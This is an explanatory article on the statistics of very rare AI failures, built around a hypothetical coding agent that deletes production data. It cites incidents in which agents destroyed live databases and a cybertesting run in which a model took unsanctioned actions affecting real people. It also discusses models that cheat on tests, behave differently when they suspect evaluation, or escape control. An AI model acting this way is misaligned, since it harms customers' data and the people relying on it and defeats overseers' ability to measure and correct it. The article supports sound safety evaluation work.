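# Estimating and Reporting Very Small Probabilities of Catastrophic AI Model Failures

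## What one in a million means for a model's failures

The failure probability of an AI model is the chance that a defined failure occurs in one unit of exposure, such as a single response, a task or a year of deployment. For the most serious failures, people hope this probability is one in a million or less. Estimating it draws on the statistics of rare events and the psychology of judgement. The main difficulty is that a model handles far more queries in public use than in testing. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, developers test a model on thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore occur daily in public use.

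A hypothetical coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its customers' systems, handles 20 million tasks a year. The failure its developer worries about most is the unauthorized, irreversible deletion of production data, the live data on which a business runs. Before release, the developer ran the agent on 30,000 test tasks representative of that work, and this failure never occurred. That result is consistent with a failure probability of one in a million per task, which implies about 20 deletions a year. It is also consistent, though only barely, with one in ten thousand, which implies about 2,000.

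Companies usually describe such rates in words. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI writes that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". When GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files in the summer of 2026, the company said this happens extremely rarely, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. By everyday standards, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million are both extremely rare. The hypothetical agent would delete files 2,000 times a year at the first rate and once every five years at the second.

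### The event, the unit and the population

A failure probability refers to a defined event, and real incidents show how much the definition matters. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had declared a freeze on all changes. That deletion was clearly unauthorized. OpenAI warns of a less clear case in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, where a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask a command that destroys data. The user authorized the cleaning, but whether that covers the loss of data depends on the definition. A definition limited to breaches of an explicit prohibition will produce fewer failures from the same logs than one that also includes deletions the user plainly never intended.

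"Irreversible" is no easier to define. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the cloud provider restored the data days later, apparently in full. The deletion would therefore have counted as irreversible on the day it happened, but not by the end of the week. A workable definition sets a deadline and says whose recovery efforts count, for instance "the customer cannot restore the data with its own means within 24 hours". Testing also needs such a definition, because the grader, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, normally has to decide long before anyone knows whether a recovery would have succeeded.

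A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure, such as a task or a tool call. A single run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the hypothetical agent makes 200 calls per task, one failure in a million tasks is one failure in 200 million calls. A reader who confuses the two units will misjudge the failure rate by a factor of 200.

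The population of inputs deserves the most care, because changing it can change the failure probability even when the model stays the same. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the GPT-5.6 deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and ran the agent without a sandbox, which keeps an agent's commands away from the rest of the machine. Suppose that one task in a thousand runs this way, that the agent deletes production data in one in a thousand of those tasks, and that the risk from all other tasks is negligible. The overall failure probability is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If customers start running one task in a hundred this way, the probability rises to one in 100,000.

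*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition. It generates prompts from an explicit artificial distribution and estimates how often a model's answer passes a severity threshold, such as extreme length. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model. The paper offers them as reference measures for comparing models and warns against reading them as deployment rates. Most safety tests fail to measure deployment rates for more ordinary reasons. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they cover too little, they are unrepresentative, and models can generally recognize them as tests.

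The estimate therefore depends on the 30,000 test tasks being representative, which they will be only for a limited time. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal changes among the things that can make past traffic a poor guide to future traffic. The estimate therefore needs to state the period it covers. "One in a million per task, for this version, with these permissions, on the mix of tasks expected in the coming year" is clumsy, but somebody could later check it.

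### From one task to a year

If each of n tasks fails independently with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)^n.

When p is small, (1−p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and when np is also well below 1, the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1−p)^n, is close to np. This approximation is always a little too high, and it breaks down as np approaches 1. The expected number of failures is exactly np, however large np is.

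With 20 million tasks a year and a failure probability of 10^-6 per task, the agent's developer should expect 20 failures a year, and a year without any is practically impossible. At 10^-8, the expected number is 0.2. The exact formula gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in the year, compared with 20% from the approximation. To keep the chance of any failure during the year to one in a million, the developer needs a failure probability per task of 5 × 10^-14, or one in 20 trillion.

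The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a 10^-6 probability of a harmful output, it would produce one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%, so more than a third of days would have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers this case and, in a footnote, approximates that probability as np, the number of queries times the probability per query, which is 1.

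Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one for software. A faulty update to a shared tool, for example, could make 20 of the agent's tasks fail at once. If all failures came in batches of 20, a failure probability of 10^-6 would still give an expected 20 failures a year, but there would be only one batch a year on average, and the chance of any failure at all would drop from near certainty to 63%. Because the expected number stays the same under this kind of dependence, it is the safer of the two figures to calculate first.

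A person or a model can state the same probability in several forms, called response scales. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 10.

| Response scale | Higher candidate | One in a million | A hundred times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| One-in-X | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
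| Frequency, per 100 million tasks | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Odds | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 99,999,999 |
| Log-odds | about −4 | about −6 | about −8 |
| Expected failures in 20 million tasks | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |

When a probability is this small, it practically equals the odds, so the base-10 log-odds are effectively the probability's power of ten. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, and once an event is rare, each step of −1 makes it about ten times rarer. The forms are mathematically equivalent, but people may not answer equally well in all of them.

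### Input chance and output chance

Whether a given task ends in a deletion depends on two chance events, which input arrives and which output the model gives to it. The output varies because language models normally pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same request can end differently on a second run. The per-query failure probability, p(x), is the chance that the query x produces the failure when the model answers it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the "elicitation probability", although "elicitation" more often means questioning someone for a probability judgement. Angell and colleagues call it "query-risk". The overall failure probability p is the average of p(x) over the population of inputs. For a known list of queries with one answer each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1−p(x_i)),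 which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for every query.

An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that one task in a million contains something that always makes the agent fail, or that every task carries the same one-in-a-million risk. Both cases give 20 expected deletions a year. In the first case, rerunning a failed task reproduces the failure, and an engineer who finds the cause can remove it. In the second, a rerun almost certainly succeeds, and there is no particular input to fix.

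Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general rule, which splits the total variance of a test score into data variance, from the draw of questions, and prediction variance, from the draw of answers to a fixed question. For a failure that either happens or does not, the rule reads

p(1−p) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1−p(x))].

The second term is zero for the traps, and the first term is zero for the uniform risk. The split also affects how to allocate test runs. To estimate the overall rate, running 30,000 different tasks once each is at least as good as running 3,000 tasks ten times each, because ten runs of one task share whatever is peculiar to it. Repeated runs are useful for estimating p(x) itself.

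Researchers often study one source of randomness at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities from 10^-5 down to 10^-9 in small models that always choose the most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and sample the outputs. They put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

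The same experiments show that output chance depends heavily on how a request is worded, so that result does not establish that output chance is the larger worry. Angell and colleagues used another model to produce 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. For one request, about ways to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 9.3 × 10^-7 per query, or nearly one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which a user would regard as the same question, the estimate was 0.19, or about one in five.

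In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration of failures in school mathematics problems whose names and numbers they varied systematically. In one problem template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their procedure favors such a finding because they took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes much of the randomness in the model's output. Wang compared pairs of models on ordinary benchmarks and found that the noise from answers typically exceeds the noise from questions. Neither study concerns destructive actions by agents, and it would be rash to assume that the hypothetical agent's deletions resemble only the traps or only the uniform risk.

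### Repeatable failures and single catastrophes

Deleting production data is a repeatable failure because tasks keep arriving after a deletion. Its probability is a real-world rate, even if nobody has measured it yet. Anyone who observed enough tasks could estimate it by dividing the number of deletions by the number of tasks.

Some feared AI catastrophes are single events, such as a particular model escaping its developer's control next year and doing irreversible damage. There are no comparable years to sample from, and if the catastrophe happened, there might be no second trial. "One in a million" here expresses a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that the event will happen, given what they know. Two well-informed people may give probabilities that differ a thousandfold, and no count will ever show which of them was right. Their beliefs must still follow the rules of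 probability, so neither can coherently consider the catastrophe more likely than a step that must come before it. Some of those steps may be repeatable, such as an attempt to get around an access control, and tests can replace some of the guesswork about them.

Both kinds of probability apply to the coding agent. Its failure rate is a fact about the world, but after 30,000 tests without a failure, any statement about that rate is partly a belief. Direct sampling, which means running the model on ordinary inputs and counting failures, would take too many runs to remove that doubt. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of 10^-5 with a standard error of 10^-6 takes about ten million samples. The same relative precision at 10^-6 takes a hundred million, or five years of the agent's work. OpenAI says that its method, which replays past conversations with a new model, cannot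 be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Extrapolation can estimate rarer failures by extending a pattern in the observed data, such as the rise of the highest per-query probabilities as the number of queries grows, but Jones and colleagues have to assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Someone who knows that the sales team plans to make full access the default next spring has reason to doubt that assumption, and the 30,000 results don't reflect that plan. But that person has probably never seen enough one-in-a-million events to judge such a probability by intuition, and needs the data as a check.

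## What testing without a failure can establish

Thirty thousand test tasks without a deletion make a high failure probability implausible, and a short calculation shows how high. As before, n independent tasks with failure probability p all pass with probability (1−p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

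(1−p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1−p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at 3/30,000, or one in ten thousand. At that rate, the hypothetical coding agent could make 2,000 deletions a year over its 20 million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure, and the agent could still make 20 deletions a year.

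The bound is an upper limit on the failure probability, not an estimate of it. If the true probability were one in 10,000, the agent would have a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. At one in 100,000 the chance would be 74%, at one in a million 97%, and at one in a hundred million 99.97%. A test without failures is therefore evidence against the highest of these rates but does little to distinguish among the others. The 95% describes the method, which over many tests gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below this particular bound, which would also require a prior, an opinion about the rate from before the test.

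*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organization RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes uses a lower confidence level, 50%, for vehicle components. At that level the 3 in the rule becomes 0.69, and the same 30,000 tasks give a bound of one in 43,000. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound is one in 6,500. A developer who leaves out the confidence level can therefore make the same test look more than six times better by using 50% instead of 99%.

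### Allowing for a few failures

If k of the n tasks fail, the exact upper bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σ C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k.

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i tasks fail. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the earlier one. For small p the solution is close to a constant divided by n, where the constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One deletion in the 30,000 tasks would raise the upper bound to 1.6 × 10^-4, or about 3,200 deletions a year. It would also give a 95% lower bound of about 1.7 × 10^-6, whereas a test without failures cannot give a lower bound above zero.

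| Upper bound wanted (95%) | Tasks needed, no failure | Tasks needed, one failure | Tasks needed, three failures | Deletions a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 47 million | 78 million | 2 |
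| 1 in 100,000,000 | 300 million | 470 million | 780 million | 0.2 |

Basing a test budget on the column for clean runs is risky. An agent whose true failure rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure. Even an agent ten times safer would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a system that is good enough the producer's risk.

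### One safe answer to one query

The same arithmetic applies when a tester puts one query to a model repeatedly. After one safe answer, the 95% upper bound on that query's failure probability is 95%, so a single answer establishes almost nothing about the query. The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, which covered Llama-3.1-8B and four other small models, shows how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query.

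| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking: Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each query had about 1,000 answers. The right-hand column can only rise as the number of answers grows, however, and a request counts there whether one answer in 10,000 was harmful or half of them were. It measures how many requests carry some risk, and says little about the size of that risk. Even 10,000 safe answers leave a bound of three in 10,000 for that request. Ten harmful answers out of 10,000 give an exact two-sided 95% interval from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 1.8 × 10^-4.)

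The coding agent's 30,000 single runs therefore bound its average failure probability, but they are not a list of tasks that it performs safely.

### Older arguments from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, which is commonly required to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

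In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate fails about once in ten billion hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

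Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are slow in service but quick to test. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing take only 16 days. The coding agent is closer to this exception than to an autopilot, because its target applies to each task and its developer can run many copies at once. If a task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies finish three million tasks in three weeks. Judging the results is harder, and Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. At five minutes of human checking per task, three million tasks would take one person about 125 working years, so the developer will need an automatic grader.

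Parallel testing has limits too. The target is a deletion probability of 5 × 10^-14 per task, which would keep the yearly chance of any deletion to one in a million. Showing that the agent meets this target would take 60 trillion tasks without a deletion, as many as the agent would do in three million years.

Developers also fix the failures they find, but reaching a very small failure probability this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as the number of removed bugs rose from one to six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In some large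 systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long clean run before a repair is only weak evidence about the version after it.

Littlewood and Strigini also show, without using a confidence level, how little a clean record establishes. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run as long again without one. For the coding agent, that means even odds of completing another 30,000 tasks, or about 13 hours of work, without a deletion. The same formula gives a 0.15% chance of a whole year without a deletion. Giving better odds would require good reasons from outside the test to expect a safer agent.

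Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can give a very small probability from a few thousand tests of each, but the result is reliable only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that the agent attempts an unauthorized deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and that a second model, which reviews its commands, misses one in 1,000 deletions that the developer has planted. The product, one in a million, is correct only if the reviewer is as good at catching the agent's real mistakes as the planted ones. It may not be, because a command that confuses the agent may well confuse the reviewer. Butler and Finelli discuss the same problem in aircraft, where several teams write a program separately and the computers vote on the output. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they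 would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to some inputs being harder than others for everyone.

Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-run formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, but a fleet of that size would probably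 consist of cars already in use by the public. The coding agent's developer faces the same trade-off on a shorter timescale. Customers would supply three million tasks in eight weeks, but at a failure rate of one in a million, three of those tasks would be expected to lose data.

These arguments are strong against relying on testing alone to show extreme reliability, but weaker against testing for more modest targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes the same distinction in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

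### Correlated and unrepresentative tasks

The rule of three assumes that the 30,000 tasks are independent trials. Suppose the developer wrote 300 templates and varied each one 100 times. If all variants of a template pass or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to one in 100, or 200,000 deletions a year. Real variants will probably fall between full independence and full correlation. A test without failures can't show where they fall, so the developer has to look for correlation in milder, more common failures, such as edits outside the requested folder. If those cluster in a few templates, customers or tool versions, deletions may too.

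A test can also sample the wrong population, even if it consists of 30,000 unrelated tasks. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no measure of an environment's difficulty that would let them convert one site's figure into another's. For language models, small differences in wording can be enough to change reliability. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 harmful requests, and 11% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. When they replaced each request with the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the share rose to 61%.

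If the coding agent's risk comes from the one task in 1,000 that runs with full access to the machine, a test environment that never grants full access will never reveal that risk. Even a representative sample of 30,000 tasks would include only about 30 with full access. If each of those had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a deletion, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no deletions among them. Importance sampling addresses this shortage by testing risky tasks more often and correcting the estimate afterwards. The developer can also find mismatches between testing and live use, without waiting for a deletion, by comparing permissions, tools and session lengths in the test set with those in live logs.

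### Errors by the grader

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. In three million tasks, it will flag about 300 harmless tasks alongside three real deletions. An estimate based on the raw count would be about a hundred times too high. People can correct this kind of error with fairly little work by reviewing the 303 flagged cases.

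Missed failures are harder to correct because they are hidden among nearly three million passes. If the grader detects a share s of real deletions, a run with no detected failures bounds only the rate of detectable deletions, and the upper bound on the true failure probability becomes 3/(ns). A grader that catches half of real deletions doubles the agent's bound to one in 5,000, or 4,000 deletions a year. Estimating s requires known failures, which are a poor guide to kinds of failure that no one has noticed yet. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted models' attempts to cheat on its tests, it revised its automatic monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it for misses against cheating that people had identified. It still treats the counts as lower bounds.

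To detect deletions, a program can compare the database before and after each task, which should be more reliable than having a model review the transcript. Deciding whether the user authorized the loss still requires judgement, and people should recheck every flagged task and a random sample of those that passed.

Grader error also complicates the repeated-sampling results. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges make mistakes but give no false-alarm rate for theirs. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would show at least one "harmful" answer after 10,000 tries. In their table, however, only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms on its answers, if spread evenly, cannot have been much more frequent than one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could not explain why 74% of requests produced a flagged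 answer from Llama-3.1-8B, although a judge may err more often on one model's style than on another's.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so even a perfectly representative set of tasks can give misleading results. Suppose the coding agent suspected a test in 90% of its tasks and behaved safely whenever it did. Only the other 3,000 of the 30,000 tasks would then be informative, and the bound would be one in 1,000, or 20,000 deletions a year.

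That calculation is a worst case, because a model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. An agent that mistakes a production database for a disposable copy and deletes it will probably do the same in a test. An agent that knowingly ignores restrictions might do so less often in a test because it expects scrutiny, or more often because it believes the data are fake. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues that developers have measured how often test awareness appears when they should have measured how it changes results. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema finds almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer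 or less safe, or by how much.

Testers can try to make the test harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. UK AISI reports that models considered that they were being tested substantially less often in its simulation than in the open-source tool on which it was built. It also ran, in the simulation, tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. UK AISI still lists test awareness and the small number of scenarios as limits on such findings. Test awareness can be severe enough to make a test uninformative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it could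 learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

The coding agent's developer can look for the effect by comparing how often the agent commits minor violations in tasks where it says it suspects a test and in tasks where it does not. Its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognized a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it. A higher rate of the same minor violations in live use than in matched test tasks would be stronger evidence of the effect. That comparison depends on catching violations in live use, which may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening.

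### Incident counts without exposure

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but calculating a failure rate from them requires the total number of tasks performed. The Replit and PocketOS deletions prove that coding agents can destroy production data. But if we don't know how many comparable tasks such agents performed, two deletions are as consistent with a failure probability of one in 10,000 as with one in a hundred million. Trends are just as ambiguous, because if reported deletions double while use quadruples, the rate has halved. The count may also be incomplete. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included.

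Even a small count is useful when the exposure is known. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, or roughly 850 per 100 million miles. That rate is far above the human figure, but seven of the crashes were too minor to require an official report. The other four correspond to about 310 per 100 million miles, with an exact 95% interval from about 80 to 790, so they do not show that the cars crashed more often than people.

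Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a similar pair of numbers for an AI agent. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The exact 95% interval for that rate is about 10% to 36%. The interval applies to a hacking exercise with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Estimating the rate for ordinary coding work would require counting such actions across a separate set of coding tasks.

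## Choosing the scale: percentages, one-in-X, odds or log-odds

After 30,000 test tasks without a deletion, the coding agent's deletion probability could still be anything below about one in 10,000. The agent's developer can try to narrow that range by questioning people who know the agent, but their answers may depend on the form of the question. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked laypeople how often various illnesses and injuries kill those affected, using four mathematically equivalent questions. The estimates differed greatly between questions. For car accidents, the highest average was 220 times the lowest. For the coding agent, a 220-fold difference would be the difference between an estimate of 20 deletions a year and one of 4,400.

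Most experiments on response scales study either people who give estimates or people who read them. A scale that works well for an engineer giving an estimate may still mislead the manager who reads it.

### What each scale can record

When a failure probability falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the percentage falls from 0.001% to 0.0001%, and the base-10 log-odds fall from −5 to −6. These two probabilities are less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart on a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, but more than a centimetre apart on a line of the same length from −8 to 0 in log-odds.

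Online surveys often make percentages coarser still. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche judgements in Scotland, used a slider that accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100. On that slider, an engineer who thinks the probability is one in a million must choose between 0%, which means never, and 1%, which means 200,000 deletions a year. A box that accepts decimals removes that limit, but people then have to count zeros. For example, an engineer who types 0.000001 into a box marked "%" understates a one-in-a-million belief by a factor of 100.

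The one-in-X scale avoids decimals and can express any probability, however small. Its drawback is that a larger number means a smaller risk. Equal steps in X also have unequal effects. Going from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 halves the failure rate, while going from one in 1,000,000 to one in 1,010,000 lowers it by only about 1%.

With frequencies, the denominator sets the smallest whole-number answer above zero. If the question is "how many tasks in 10,000?", that answer is one in 10,000, a rate that the test has already made implausible. Asking "how many of next year's 20 million tasks?" allows answers down to one in 20 million.

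Odds have no such floor, but people can easily reverse them or mistake "1 to 4" for "1 in 4". Confusing "to" with "in" matters a great deal near one in two but hardly at all at one in a million. Log-odds give every factor of ten the same space, but respondents have to know that −6 means a rarer event than −5 and that half a unit is a factor of about three. A line with equally spaced labels of "1 in 1,000", "1 in 10,000" and so on has practically the same spacing, and people can use it without understanding logarithms. Neither scale can show a probability of zero, so the designer has to add a separate box for "never".

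### Odds and probabilities in a game of chips

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan compared scales using a task whose correct answer can be calculated. An experimenter draws poker chips from one of two bags, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with 30% red and 70% blue. After each draw, a student judges which bag the chips are coming from. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Drawing eight more red chips than blue therefore justifies odds of about 880 to 1 on the mostly red bag.

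Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, includes an experiment with 15 male students in three groups of five. Students in the probability group divided 100 washers between two pegs. Another group stated odds aloud, and the last group set a pointer on a line with logarithmically spaced odds. All three groups stayed much too close to even odds. The report describes their answers with the formula

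log L* = k log L,

where L is the strength of the evidence according to Bayes' theorem, expressed as a ratio, and L* is the strength implied by the student's answer. A perfect student would have a k of 1. The group value was 0.31 for spoken odds and 0.345 for the logarithmic line, while the five students with washers had values between 0.15 and 0.31. At a k of 0.345, evidence worth a million to one moves a person only to about 117 to 1.

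By the third draw, the spoken-odds group was 43% more accurate than the washer group, and the logarithmic group was 60% more accurate. By the twentieth draw, these advantages had shrunk to 22% and 24%. Each group had five students, so the small difference between the two odds scales could easily be chance. Students on the logarithmic line had k values from 0.17 to 0.76, so the lowest did no better than some students with washers.

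Part of the advantage came simply from finer resolution. With 100 washers, the most extreme answer short of certainty is 99 to 1, but a lead of six chips already justifies odds of 161 to 1. That limit is still a good reason to avoid a scale with 100 steps when estimating a rare failure.

Asking for odds also led some students to report the wrong ratio. In their second session, with 60–40 bags, three of the five students who spoke their odds and four of the five who used the logarithmic line gave the ratio of red to blue chips drawn so far, so the experimenters could not use the results. An engineer could make the same mistake by giving the ratio of failures to successes in the last test log as the odds of a deletion next year.

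Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that answers came closest to Bayes' theorem when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale. The experiment could measure accuracy because the chips determined the right answer. The finding supports a logarithmic scale for people who have relevant evidence but are too timid in using it. It is less clear how much of that timidity any scale could correct. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributed it to the way people give their answers, while other psychologists thought that people mainly fail to combine many pieces of evidence. A better scale helps only with the part caused by how people give their answers, and students who used the logarithmic scale still fell far short of the right answers.

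People can also be overconfident, and odds may make this worse. *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events* compared the two scales with 50 people, who had to identify the correct event and say how sure they were. Odds gave significantly more extreme answers than probabilities, but the difference was small and came largely from the coarse first steps of the odds scale, 1:1 and 2:1. Answers on both scales were too extreme given how often people picked the correct event. For a rare failure, this is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk, for example by putting it at one in a million tasks when the failure happens once in a thousand.

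### Deaths per 100,000 and survivors per death

The chip experiments gave people all the evidence they needed. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked about facts that people know only vaguely, which is closer to the situation of an engineer judging a new agent. In their first experiment, 158 people estimated the deadliness of 20 conditions, and each person answered one of four kinds of question. For influenza, the questions were in substance:

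- Out of every 100,000 people who have it, how many die?
- Last year 80 million people had it. How many of them died?
- For each person who dies of it, how many have it and survive?
- In a normal year 5,000 people die of it. How many have it and survive?

The table shows selected answers, converted to deaths per 100,000 people affected. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

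| Condition | Actual rate | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths, given the number of cases | Survivors per death | Survivors, given the number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental problems | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Influenza | 6 | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 |
| Diabetes | 800 | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 |
| Car accidents | 2,500 | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 |
| Cancer | 37,500 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 |
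| Typical error of a single answer, all 20 conditions | | 11-fold | 10-fold | 33-fold | 13-fold |

"Survivors per death" is a question about odds, and it produced by far the worst answers. Across all 20 conditions, the actual rates ranged from 1 to 37,500 per 100,000, but the averages for the group asked this question ranged only from 2 to 188. Its members also agreed least with one another, and five of the 40 answered in percentages despite the instructions. Odds helped the students in the chip game, where the correct answer started at even odds and grew one draw at a time, but they did not help people who had to produce a large ratio without a starting point.

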